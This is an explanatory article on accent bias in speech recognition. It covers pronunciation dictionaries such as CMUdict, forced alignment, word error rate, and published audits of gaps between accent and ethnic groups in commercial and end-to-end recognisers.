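# Accent bias in speech recognition and adapted pronunciation dictionaries

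## How a recogniser uses a pronunciation dictionary, and what an accent changes

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Dictation software, phone assistants and automatic captions depend on it, but it works better for some speakers than for others. According to Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), speech is generally easier to recognise in the variety a system was trained on, and regional or ethnic varieties can be quite difficult for a system trained only on standard speech. Accent bias is the resulting difference in errors between groups of speakers.

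One proposed remedy for accent bias changes only the recogniser's pronunciation dictionary, a table that gives one or more sequences of speech sounds for every word the recogniser can output. Whoever wrote the table had particular speakers in mind. An adapted dictionary lists the sounds that speakers of another accent use. How much it can help depends on how the recogniser uses the dictionary and how the accents differ.

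### From sound to words

A hybrid recogniser has three separate parts. The acoustic model scores how well a stretch of sound fits each phone (a speech sound as the recogniser labels it, such as the first sound of "thin"). The pronunciation dictionary, or lexicon, links phones to words. The language model scores how likely a sequence of words is. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (Sainath, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2017) points out that developers train these parts independently, on different data, and that people write the dictionary by hand. Strictly, "hybrid" refers to systems in which a neural network does the acoustic scoring inside an older statistical framework. As Li (2021) explains in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, the network replaced only the earlier method of scoring sound, so the dictionary does the same job in hybrid systems as in the older ones.

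When someone says "she ate cheese", the recogniser first cuts the recording into short overlapping slices called frames, typically one every 10 milliseconds. An average word in conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, so the phrase fills about 75 frames. The acoustic model scores every frame against every phone. The first frames fit SH best, the next ones IY (the vowel of "eat"), and so on through EY, T, CH, IY and Z. The dictionary lists "she" as SH IY, "ate" as EY T and "cheese" as CH IY Z, so the recogniser can divide the string into three words. "Eight" is also EY T, so the recogniser uses the language model to choose "ate", because "she ate cheese" is a much more likely sequence than "she eight cheese".

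In practice the three steps run together. The recogniser searches for the word sequence W, with some phone sequence Q, that gives the recording X the highest value of

P(X | Q) × P(Q | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model supplies the first term, the dictionary the second and the language model the third. If the dictionary lists only one pronunciation for a word, the second term is 1 for that pronunciation and 0 for all others. When a speaker uses a different phone, the recogniser can therefore reach the right word only by matching the sound to the listed phones, even though the speaker did not use all of them.

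Suppose a speaker begins "thin" with T in a sentence about thin slices of cheese. The dictionary has TH IH N for "thin" and T IH N for "tin". The sound fits T twenty times better than TH, while the language model rates "thin slices" ten times more likely than "tin slices". The recogniser multiplies these scores, which favours "tin" by two to one. If the dictionary also lists T IH N as a second pronunciation of "thin", with equal weight, both words fit the sound equally well, and the language model's score makes the output "thin". The numbers are invented, but this is the whole mechanism by which an adapted dictionary could reduce errors.

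### What the entries look like

For English the usual starting point is CMUdict, the Carnegie Mellon Pronouncing Dictionary, which has more than 134,000 entries in North American pronunciation. Two of its words look like this:

| Word | CMUdict phones | Ordinary respelling |
|---|---|---|
| NATURAL | N AE1 CH ER0 AH0 L | NATCH-er-ul |
| HELLO | HH AH L OW | huh-LOH |
| HELLO (second pronunciation) | HH EH L OW | heh-LOH |

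The digits in the first entry mark vowel stress, with 1 for main stress, 2 for secondary stress and 0 for none. Recognisers usually drop them, and npm's *CMUSphinxDict*, a small program for looking up words, prints "hello" without them.

CMUdict uses 39 phones, which make up its phone set. The dictionary and the acoustic model must share a phone set, because the model cannot score a phone it was never trained on. According to the documentation of NLTK, a software library for language processing, 119,400 of the 127,069 words in release 0.6 of the dictionary (94%) had exactly one pronunciation. Many of the extra pronunciations record fast speech, which does not help someone with a different accent. On its *CMUdict* page, Carnegie Mellon University describes the dictionary as one of US English, does not guarantee its accuracy or its fitness for any purpose, and warns that errors and omissions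 remain.

### Triphones and forced alignment

A phone sounds different depending on its neighbours. The IY in "cheese" starts from CH and ends in Z, while the IY in "she ate" runs straight into another vowel. Most hybrid recognisers therefore use triphones, which model each phone according to the phones before and after it. With 39 phones there are 39 × 39 × 39, or 59,319, possible triphones, far more than most training recordings could cover, so developers group similar ones and train a shared model for each group. The dictionary itself stays in plain phones, and the software works out the triphones. Changing TH to T in the dictionary entry for "thin" therefore also changes the model that the recogniser uses for the following vowel, because the vowel has a new neighbour.

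Forced alignment uses the same components on a recording whose words are already known. According to Eleanor Chodroff's *Corpus Phonetics Tutorial* (2018), it requires a trained acoustic model and a word-level transcript. The software looks up each word of the transcript in the dictionary, joins the phones into a sequence, and finds the most probable alignment of that sequence with the recording, which shows where each phone begins and ends. If the dictionary lists several pronunciations for a word, the software also picks the one that fits best, which makes the technique useful for studying accents. But it can choose only from the listed pronunciations, so if a speaker says "thin" with a T and the dictionary lists only TH, the software labels the sound TH.

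The most widely used tool for forced alignment is the Montreal Forced Aligner, released in 2016. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026), in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, tested it on four sets of recordings in English, Japanese and Korean and found that its phone boundaries were off by less than 15 milliseconds on average. That is close to the limit of the method. As *Tradition or Innovation* (2024) explains, the aligner works in steps of 10 milliseconds and cannot make a phone shorter than 30, because each phone model has at least three states, each lasting at least one step. If the dictionary lists a sound that the speaker drops, that sound still takes up at least 30 milliseconds of the alignment.

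Montreal Forced Aligner's *Pronunciation dictionary format* page gives five weighted pronunciations of "the" as an example. The one with the highest weight, 0.99, begins with D, while the two that begin with the standard first sound of "then" have weights of 0.01 and 0.02. Users can assign a British dictionary to some speakers and an American one to the rest, provided that the acoustic model is compatible with both. The aligner treats a word as "unknown" if it is missing from the dictionary and has no hyphen or apostrophe at which to split it.

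Alignment is also part of training. According to the Montreal Forced Aligner's *User Guide*, the software first aligns its training recordings using models that ignore context, then using triphone models, which take the neighbouring sounds into account. So the acoustic model learns what TH sounds like from whatever audio the aligner, following the dictionary, has labelled TH. If some of the speakers in those recordings said T instead, their T sounds go into the model of TH.

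### Counting the errors

Researchers measure a recogniser by its word error rate, or WER. They line up its output with a correct transcript, using the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, and count three kinds of error:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says the ten-word sentence "she ate thin slices of cheese at the kitchen table", and the recogniser returns "she ate tin slices of a cheese at kitchen table". It has substituted "tin" for "thin", inserted "a" and deleted "the", so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. Insertions can push the WER above 100%. Rates can be very high in real conversation. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 13-word stretch of a telephone call with ten errors, a WER of 76.9%.

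Before counting errors, evaluators normally standardise both texts by removing "um" and "uh", treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same, writing numbers in one form, and unifying British and American spelling. Without the spelling step, writing "color" for a British speaker would count as an error, even though it has nothing to do with pronunciation. WER also weights every word equally, so writing "tin" for "thin" counts as much as leaving out "the", although only the first changes the meaning.

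The accent gap is the WER for one accent group minus the WER for a reference group, under stated conditions, which can easily affect WER more than accent does. Jurafsky and Martin put typical error rates at 1.4% for clearly recorded American audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. We would learn very little about accents by comparing one group reading aloud with another group chatting over a meal.

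### One network instead of three parts

An end-to-end recogniser turns sound into text with a single neural network, usually without a dictionary or phone set. In one common design, used by OpenAI's Whisper, an encoder converts the audio into a long series of numbers, and a decoder writes the text one letter or word fragment at a time, using both the audio and the text it has written so far. Because each piece of text depends on the previous ones, the decoder learns its own language model during training. The network also has to learn pronunciation from the training recordings, and English spelling makes this harder. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of "knife". Its phones N, AY and F each match a stretch of sound, but it is less clear which stretch should belong to the silent K. With enough examples, the network learns the spelling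 anyway. Whisper's second version was trained on 680,000 hours of speech.

End-to-end systems have largely replaced hybrid ones. On the clean part of LibriSpeech, a standard audiobook test, Prabhavalkar and colleagues put the best published hybrid systems at a WER of about 2.3% and the best end-to-end ones at 1.8%. In 2021 Li reported that a large proportion of commercial recognisers were still hybrids, but by 2026 Jurafsky and Martin had moved hybrids to the historical notes of their chapter. Critics also object that the dictionary is expensive to write and may list pronunciations that nobody in the recordings uses. Prabhavalkar and colleagues conclude that a dictionary may help where transcribed speech is scarce, and may become unnecessary or even harmful where it is plentiful. An end-to-end recogniser with no dictionary has no entry for "thin" to correct.

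### Accent, dialect and "standard"

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect also includes vocabulary and grammar. A Scottish speaker who says "outwith" where an English speaker says "outside" is using a dialect word, whatever their accent. Hinsvark, Delworth and colleagues (2021), in *Accented Speech Recognition*, note that papers on speech recognition use the two terms interchangeably, and that most of the work they surveyed deals only with pronunciation. The distinction matters in a hybrid recogniser because adding "outwith" to the dictionary allows the recogniser to output it, but the language model determines how likely the word is, along with any unfamiliar grammar around it.

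Everyone has an accent, so in this field "standard" can only mean the variety that the dictionary describes. For CMUdict that is North American English, and by that measure a BBC newsreader is a non-standard speaker. Hinsvark and colleagues also attribute some of the difficulty recognising accented speech to dictionaries built for one canonical dialect.

In *Accents Research*, a 2004 overview from University College London, Huckvale observes that region, social class and ethnicity all define accent groups, as does first language among second-language speakers. Someone from Newcastle learned a regional accent in childhood from people who already had it, while someone who learned English after Tamil or Polish carries over sound habits from that language, usually to a degree that depends on when and how well they learned English. Second-language accents therefore tend to vary more from speaker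 to speaker, which makes a single list of pronunciations harder to write. Indian English doesn't fit neatly into either group, because most of its speakers have another first language, but it is a long-established variety with pronunciations that many of them share.

### Three kinds of difference

According to Huckvale, accents differ in the sounds themselves, the set of distinct sounds, and which words use them. A dictionary can deal with only some of these differences.

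- The same phone can sound different. Many people in Scotland and northern England say "goat" with one steady vowel, where most Americans use a vowel that glides. Both are saying G OW T. A dictionary cannot express this difference, because the label is the same for both speakers and only the acoustic model deals with the sound behind it.
- Two phones can merge, or one can split. "Father" and "bother" rhyme in most North American accents, and CMUdict writes both with AA, but most people in England use two different vowels. A dictionary can express a merger by giving both groups of words the same phone, but it can express a split only if the phone set has a label for each sound.
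- Particular words can take a different phone. In northern England "bath" has the short vowel of "trap", and in the south it has the long vowel of "palm". A dictionary can express this fully, one word at a time.

The "bath" words also show that "standard" has little to do with prestige. CMUdict lists "bath" as B AE TH, with the vowel of "at", because Americans use that vowel too. The entry roughly suits a speaker from Leeds, but a Londoner needs a new one. Changing every AE to AA would not work for London, because it would also give "trap" and "back" the wrong vowel. The change has to apply only to "bath", "brass", "ask" and the rest of their group.

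Real accents mix all three kinds, so Huckvale expects that adapting only one half of the recogniser will not be enough. Adjusting the acoustic model under a fixed dictionary does not account for words that take a different phone. Rewriting the dictionary over a fixed acoustic model does not account for changes in sound, which can be large, as when a steady vowel becomes a gliding one or a T-like stop becomes a hiss. Developers also seldom control the training recordings for accent. Suppose a British dictionary gives "bath" and "palm" the same long vowel, and some of the recorded speakers are northern. The model of that vowel is then trained on both long vowels and short northern "bath" vowels. It may work well enough for "bath" but will work poorly for "palm", and correcting the dictionary afterwards does not fix this unless someone also retrains the acoustic model.

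## Measuring the gap between groups of speakers

The accent gap reflects every difference between the two groups' recordings, including many unrelated to accent. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), for example, Whisper's large-v3 model had a word error rate of 3.64% on a public baseline dataset and did worse on new recordings from north-east and south-east Scotland. The paper lists several possible reasons besides accent. The baseline recordings may have been in Whisper's training data, the Scottish recordings may be harder to transcribe, and the two sets may follow different transcription styles. Any of these could produce a gap even if Whisper handled Scottish accents well.

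### Making the numbers comparable

The simplest way to keep the comparison fair is to have everyone read the same text, so that no group has more rare names or longer sentences than another. But people usually read aloud more carefully than they talk, so a gap measured on read speech may understate the gap in conversation.

Recording conditions also have to match across groups. Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, tested recognisers for the bank NatWest on spoken questions about money. Average WER rose from 6.0% on the clean recordings to 28.6% after they simulated poor devices and compressed audio, a far larger difference than any accent gap they found.

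Both groups' transcripts need the same normalisation, and the people who write the correct transcripts need to follow the same conventions. If a transcriber in Aberdeen writes "cannae" and the recogniser outputs "can't", the word counts as an error even though the output is arguably correct.

The averaging method also affects a group's word error rate (WER). The usual method divides the group's total errors by its total words, which gives more weight to people who speak more. Suppose one speaker says 5,000 words with a WER of 40%, and nine others say 500 words each with a WER of 10%. The pooled WER is 26%, while the average of the ten speakers' individual WERs is 13%.

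The uncertainty also depends mainly on the number of speakers, because a thousand sentences from two people are still evidence about only two people. If speakers within each group vary with a standard deviation of s, and each group has n speakers, the 95% interval around the gap extends on either side by about

1.96 × s × √(2/n)

If the standard deviation between speakers (s) is 7 points, which is realistic for British speakers, a comparison with 20 speakers per group has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. A measured gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes nearly 100 speakers per group, and few audits have that many.

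### Difference or ratio

Suppose a company updates its recogniser, and both groups benefit:

| | Reference group WER | Accent group WER | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| After the update | 3% | 9% | 6 points | 3.0 |

Someone in the accent group who dictates a 100-word message used to have about 20 errors to correct and now has 9. The gap measures the extra work their accent causes, which has fallen from 10 corrections per message to 6. The ratio has risen, from twice as many corrections as the reference group to three times as many, because the update removed 70% of the reference group's errors and only 55% of theirs. To judge whether the recogniser is good enough to use, they need their own group's error rate, now 9%, rather than the gap or the ratio.

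Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on native Dutch adults and tested it on children, teenagers, older people and non-native speakers. They then added altered copies of the training recordings, some sped up or slowed down. For people reading aloud, the reference group's word error rate (WER) fell from 9.5% to 6.9%. The average gap barely changed, from 30.5 points to 30.3, but as a multiple of the reference group's WER it grew from 3.2 to 4.4. The WER for non-native adults did not improve, going from 57.2% to 57.5%.

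Patel and colleagues also tested Whisper's small model on conversational Dutch. The reference group had a WER of 54.1%, and the other groups averaged only 1.6 points more. After extra training on native adult speech, the reference group's WER fell to 22.7% and the other groups' average fell from 55.7% to 48.6%, so the gap widened to 25.9 points. Judged by the gap alone, the original model was much fairer, although its WER was above 50% for most groups. Patel and colleagues advise against relying on averages and suggest looking at medians and standard deviations as well. An audit should at least publish each group's WER, because readers can calculate the gap and the ratio from those figures but can't calculate the WERs from the gap or the ratio alone.

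### Audits of American speech

The best-known audit is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, which Koenecke and colleagues published in 2020. They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, summarises the results as an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a gap of 16 points and a ratio of 1.8. The gap remained when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, so differences in wording could not explain it. These figures are dated because they describe products from before 2020.

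*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) covers four of the same companies, using recordings of four ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest, including the Yakama, a Native American people of Washington State.

| System | White | African American | Chicanx | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
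| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Averaged over the four systems, the gaps are 5 points for African American speakers, 6 for Yakama speakers and 8 for Chicanx speakers. The paper describes the gaps as consistent across systems, but its figures are more mixed. For African American speakers, the gap is 10 points with Apple and Google, 2 with Amazon and zero with IBM. How the systems compare also depends on the measure. For Chicanx speakers, Amazon has a smaller gap than Apple (6 points against 10) but a larger ratio (1.9 against 1.7). Most Chicanx users would still be better off with Amazon, whose WER for them is slightly lower than Apple's for white speakers.

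The two audits don't establish that the gap for Black speakers fell from 16 points to 5, because they used different speakers from different places. The Pacific Northwest speakers may have had accents that were already easier for the recognisers to transcribe in 2020.

### British accents with identical wording

In *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*, Hung, Cardoso and colleagues removed differences in wording by having ten men, two for each of five British varieties, perform the same scripted answers to 15 interview questions. Google's speech-to-text service transcribed the answers. Two phoneticians also checked two answers per speaker for 61 accent features, such as whether "foot" and "strut" have the same vowel. The researchers measured speaking speed by the average length of a phone (a single speech sound), which is longer in slower speech.

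| Speaker | WER | Average phone length |
|---|---|---|
| Urban West Yorkshire 1 | 9% | 72 ms |
| Urban West Yorkshire 2 | 10% | 72 ms |
| General Northern 1 | 11% | 71 ms |
| Estuary 2 | 12% | 69 ms |
| Multicultural London 1 | 15% | 64 ms |
| Received Pronunciation 1 | 16% | 70 ms |
| General Northern 2 | 18% | 63 ms |
| Received Pronunciation 2 | 18% | 68 ms |
| Estuary 1 | 22% | 67 ms |
| Multicultural London 2 | 31% | 62 ms |

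Both speakers of Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent of England, did worse than both speakers from West Yorkshire. Hung and colleagues class the West Yorkshire, Estuary and Multicultural London varieties as marginalised. The six speakers of those varieties average 16.5% and the other four average 15.8%, so the two groups barely differ.

Speaking speed had the strongest effect. The three slowest speakers had the lowest error rates, and the fastest had the highest. Across all ten speakers, the correlation between phone length and WER was about −0.78. Accent still seems to matter among people who speak at similar speeds. The two Multicultural London speakers differed by only 2 milliseconds per phone, but the one with more accent features had twice the WER. The two Estuary speakers showed the same pattern. The West Yorkshire speakers, however, used many accent features and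 had the best results, perhaps because they spoke slowly.

With two speakers per variety, these results are only suggestive. The researchers recorded speaking speed but did not hold it constant, and ten people are too few to separate its effect from that of accent. Still, the study shows why accent comparisons should check speed. It also shows how much speakers of one variety can differ, which makes a single WER for "London speakers" unreliable.

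The NatWest test is larger and more recent. Ninety people each recorded at least 20 questions from a pool of 200. Haq and colleagues grouped the speakers by self-reported accent as Scottish, southern English, other British or non-British, with 20 to 26 speakers in each group. They tried 11 set-ups of current recognisers under six kinds of recording conditions. In ten of the set-ups, the WERs of the best and worst groups differed by only 1.5 to 3.3 points. Scottish speakers had a lower WER than southern English speakers in eight set-ups. The "other British" group, which combines Northern Irish, Welsh, Mancunian, Yorkshire and Midlands speakers, most often had the highest WER.

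For Scottish speakers, Haq and colleagues' results mostly do not support their opening claim that existing systems struggle with Scottish, Irish and Welsh accents. If these speakers varied as much as the ten in Hung and colleagues' study, whose WERs have a standard deviation of nearly 7 points, most of the differences between Scottish and other speakers could be due to chance in groups of this size. The one large gap came from Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, which had a WER of 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else when it processed the audio in one-second chunks.

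### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. For each dataset they compared a standard accent, American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average WER. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. Some of the newest systems still had gaps of about 10 points on simple scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech. WER for a minority accent sometimes rose between generations of systems, by as much as 65 points.

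The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. This is limited evidence of stagnation, because with 16 systems a correlation must be stronger than about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate improvement could go undetected. The headline gaps are also for the worst-served accent in each dataset, and the averages include an outdated 2021 system from Mozilla. Metzger and colleagues offer a plausible reason why gaps might persist. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in developers' own technical reports considered accent diversity at all, so a new model could get worse for Vietnamese speakers without its developers noticing.

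Larger models do not always help either. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares three sizes of Whisper by dividing the WER of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group. Between the small and the large-v3 model, this ratio fell from 4.0 to 3.1 for ethnic groups but rose from 3.2 to 5.3 for accents. The accent ratio rose because the largest model added words that nobody had said to its transcripts of Indian-accented recordings. A few transcripts with many added words can greatly raise a group's average WER, which is a good reason to report the median too.

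Broad labels such as "African English" can also hide large differences. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a set of tests for African-accented English, average WERs for Kenyan and Ugandan speakers were as low as 12% to 18%, while many systems exceeded 25% for West and North African speakers. *Accents in Speech Recognition* introduced Earnings-22, a collection of 125 recordings of company earnings calls (119 hours), and found that the accuracy of commercial recognisers varied with country of origin. These calls are closer to real use than scripted sentences, but they also differ in vocabulary and line quality, and a country is only a rough guide to how an executive speaks.

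With current recognisers, gaps between British accents are mostly 3 points or less on short, scripted questions. Gaps of 10 to 20 points are still common for the second-language accents that recognisers handle worst. The gap for Indian English could fall anywhere in this range, depending on the speaker and the model.

### What word error rate misses

WER weights all words equally, which is a particular problem when software acts on the transcript. In the NatWest test, the recognised text went to a language model that used it to look up account information. One speaker asked "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" and the recogniser produced "Hi Monte Santesco last year". The assistant gave no answer, so the customer knew to try again. Other errors were harder to spot. Recognisers sometimes turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six", and the assistant then added up spending over the wrong number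 of days with no indication of an error. "Last quarter" appeared word for word in only 43% of transcriptions.

A high WER can also be fairly harmless. With other people talking in the background, the chunked version of Qwen3-ASR had a WER of 49.8%, but the assistant still took the correct action 67% of the time because most of the errors were filler. Across all the models, WER and correct actions were closely correlated (−0.93). WER is therefore a reasonable way to choose between recognisers, but a poor guide to what any particular group of customers will experience.

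Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, recommend supplementing WER with measures that compare the meaning of the transcript with that of the original speech, and found that these revealed biases that WER did not. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) uses a more manual method to study transcripts of speech by young men from West Yorkshire and the East Midlands, sorting errors by type and judging in context whether each substituted word keeps the original meaning. This takes much longer than counting errors automatically.

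Errors can also affect how others see the speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 Americans one-minute clips of talks by South Asian men. They used AI to give each man either an American or an Indian accent, and added either accurate subtitles or error-filled ones from Google Meet, whose WER averaged 31% in their tests. On a five-point scale, viewers rated the speaker's delivery at about 3.9 with accurate subtitles and 3.5 with error-filled ones. They also rated the content lower, although the talk was the same.

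The drop was about the same for both accents. Kadoma and colleagues conclude that people whose accents cause more errors will suffer more, because they will have bad subtitles more often. This seems likely, but the experiment compared only accurate subtitles with very bad ones, so we can't infer from it what effect a gap of 3 points would have. The two sets of artificial voices sounded only slightly different in a pre-test, which may be why accent itself had no effect.

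*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four parts of the United States about what they do when a recogniser fails. Repeating themselves was reported by 83%, and stopping use of the technology by 50%. At the three sites where slowing down was a listed answer, 71% chose it. One person in Atlanta wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." The survey had no comparison group, and speakers of mainstream American English surely repeat themselves too, so it cannot show how much of this effort is due to accent. But it points to a problem with measuring gaps from ordinary use. If the people with the most errors have slowed down, changed their accent or given up, a company's own usage data will make its recogniser look fairer than it is.

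### Scoring speakers instead of transcribing them

Multimodal models can judge audio without transcribing it first. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026), a November article on the news site GeekWire, describes a University of Washington study of Google and OpenAI models in job interviews and tests. Chinese and Nigerian speakers got lower scores than Americans and Britons for reading the same script.

A speaker's score could be lower even if every word were transcribed correctly. Since the script was the same, differences in content cannot explain the lower score. In a job interview that looks like bias, but in a language test it depends on whether the test is supposed to measure pronunciation.

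*False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026), a British study of software that looks for signs of cognitive decline, found no significant difference in WER between people who spoke only English and those who also spoke other languages. But the software wrongly flagged 12% to 16% of the English-only speakers and 28% to 37% of the multilingual speakers. A better pronunciation dictionary would not have helped, because the gap was not in transcription.

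*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two recent voice models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, on spoken comprehension questions. The models answered 93.8% and 94.6% of questions correctly for General American voices, and 88.1% and 89.8% for Mandarin-accented ones. Both models' error rates were about 1.9 times as high for the Mandarin-accented voices, close to the ratio between Black and white speakers in the 2020 audit. In tests like this, a wrong answer might mean that the model misheard a word, or that it heard every word but responded differently to the voice.

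### What an outside audit cannot show about causes

Anyone testing a closed commercial recogniser can observe only the sound that goes in and the text that comes out. If it writes "tin" for "thin" more often for one group of speakers, its dictionary may not list the T pronunciation, its acoustic model may have been trained on too few of these speakers, or it may have no dictionary at all. The tester can't tell from the output which of these is true. The company may also replace the model at any time, so a repeat of the test may not be on the same system.

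Comparing recordings of the same words helps a little in locating the cause of a gap. Koenecke and colleagues attributed the gap they found to the acoustic models because it remained when people said identical phrases, which the language model should treat alike. But a test run from outside the system cannot separate the acoustic model itself from the pronunciation dictionary, or from the software that cleans and divides the audio beforehand, so "acoustic model" here can only mean all the parts that deal with sound.

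Splitting the audio into chunks can greatly affect the measured gap. The Qwen3-ASR model had a WER of 22.2% for Scottish speakers when it processed audio in one-second chunks, but only 11.4% when it received whole recordings, slightly less than for southern English speakers. Haq and colleagues could compare the two because they ran the model themselves. An auditor with access only to the chunked version would have found a gap of more than 9 points for Scottish speakers, and might well have blamed their pronunciation.

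## Finding out whether pronunciation causes the errors

An accent gap has at least six possible causes. Someone who can run a recogniser and change its parts can test these causes separately, which an outside auditor cannot do.

| Possible cause | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Too little accented speech in the training recordings | Retrain the acoustic model on the accent and leave everything else alone |
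| Sounds that fall between two of the model's phones | Align the recording with both phones: neither fits well |
| Dictionary entries that do not match | Align the recording with both pronunciations: the speaker's own fits clearly better |
| Local words missing from the dictionary | Count the out-of-vocabulary words, meaning spoken words that the dictionary lacks |
| Different grammar or phrasing | Swap in a language model trained on local text |
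| Recording conditions, speed or style | Record both groups reading the same text on the same equipment |

Speaking style can change the error rate even when the speaker and the words stay the same. Livescu's doctoral thesis on pronunciation describes an experiment in which Weintraub and colleagues compared conversation with the same sentences read by the same people as if dictating. The recogniser's error rate was almost twice as high on the conversation. Speaking speed also needs checking, since it had a stronger effect than accent among the ten British speakers Hung and colleagues compared.

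### Swapping one part at a time

The most direct way to compare several causes is to build two complete recognisers and swap their parts. Kamper, de Wet and colleagues (2013), in *Capitalising on North American speech resources*, did this for South African and American English. They trained each recogniser on about 17 hours of broadcast news, with the same 45 phones and 39,423-word vocabulary. They tested the South African recogniser on South African news, replacing one part at a time with its American counterpart.

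| Part replaced | WER | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | |
| Dictionary, with the acoustic model retrained to match | 28.6% | 0.5 points |
| Language model | 32.8% | 4.7 points |
| Dictionary, without retraining | 36.1% | 8.0 points |
| Acoustic model | 48.7% | 20.6 points |

The acoustic model had by far the largest effect, although accent may not account for the whole 20.6 points. The American recordings came from CNN television and the South African ones from radio, and the American model in this test was trained on only about half of its recordings. Training the South African recogniser on a similar subset made it 1 point worse.

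The American dictionary did little harm when the acoustic model was trained with it. Each phone's model is trained on whatever audio the dictionary assigns to that phone, so a consistently "wrong" entry can still work. The 8-point increase came from combining one country's dictionary with an acoustic model trained with the other's dictionary.

Kamper and colleagues also tested a method very close to the proposed remedy for accent bias. In a recogniser with an American acoustic model and a South African language model, they replaced the American dictionary with a South African one. The WER on South African speech rose from 49.5% to 54.0%. When they retrained the acoustic model on American speech with South African pronunciations, the WER fell to 48.7%, even with half the recordings.

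More accurate pronunciations made the recogniser worse, probably because its phone labels stood for American sounds. For example, South Africans pronounce the "kit" vowel in some words nearer the centre of the mouth, close to the first vowel of "about". An American acoustic model learns the "about" vowel mainly from short, unstressed syllables, so it may score a stressed one poorly. These were older recognisers without neural networks, but any hybrid recogniser also depends on the match between its dictionary and its acoustic model.

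Missing words had a larger effect than American pronunciations. The shared vocabulary lacked 3.78% of the words in the South African test, compared with 1.53% in the American test. A larger vocabulary of 60,698 words, chosen from South African text, reduced the share of missing words to 1.02% and the WER from 28.1% to 24.6%. Each word recovered removed about 1.3 errors, because a missing word can also cause errors in the words around it.

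Perplexity is a useful measure for checking phrasing. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the language model is choosing between at each step. On the South African test, it was 130 with the local language model and 239 with the American one. A developer can calculate it from a transcript alone, before running any audio through the recogniser.

### Aligning with both pronunciations

Swapping whole dictionaries measures the average effect over thousands of words. To examine a single word or sentence, a developer can run forced alignment twice, once with the standard pronunciation and once with the one the speaker seems to have used, and compare the scores.

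In *What Kind of Pronunciation Variation Is Hard for Triphones to Model?*, Jurafsky, Ward and colleagues used 2,780 utterances from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations. Students at Berkeley had labelled the sounds by hand. For "that is right", the standard dictionary gave DH AE T, IH Z, R AY T, while the students heard DH AE, S, R AY. The researchers used these labels to make a separate dictionary for each utterance and compared its fit with the standard dictionary's.

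After training on Switchboard, the acoustic model gave the standard pronunciations a better score in 1,557 utterances, or 56%. In 807 of these, the students' version had scored better before that training. So even when a listener correctly hears that a speaker dropped a T, the standard entry may suit the recogniser better. This recogniser was a weak prototype with a WER of 64.7%, so its scores are only a rough guide. Still, training can reverse the result, so it is best to run the check with the acoustic model intended for use.

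The check also reveals sounds that no label describes well. Livescu reports a finding by Saraçlar and Khudanpur that a changed pronunciation typically produces a sound between the standard phone and another one, rather than an entirely new phone. In that case both alignments may score poorly, and rewriting the dictionary entry only replaces one bad match with another.

### Appalachian vowels

Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025), in *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, looked for a specific accent feature that might cause the errors. They recorded people from eastern Tennessee, in Southern Appalachia, and a reference group from central Pennsylvania. Both groups read a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and the Rainbow Passage, a standard text in speech research. They then ran the recordings through DARLA, a Dartmouth College program. As its developers explain in *Toward completely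 automated vowel extraction*, DARLA transcribes uploaded speech and measures the vowels, mainly for linguists studying accents.

They examined the Southern Vowel Shift, which *Perceptual Separation of Spectrally Overlapping Vowels* (2020) describes in an Appalachian variety as a chain-like rotation of the front vowels. The vowel of "time" loses its glide, so the word sounds like "tahm". The vowel of "bait" moves towards the centre of the mouth and the vowel of "bit" moves outwards, so "fist" can sound like "feest".

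DARLA misrecognised more vowels for the Tennessee speakers, and Lai and colleagues attributed 50.2% of the errors in the Southern recordings to the shift. Recognisers mix up neighbouring vowels for everyone, though, and some of these confusions would probably happen without the shift, so it may have caused a smaller share of the errors.

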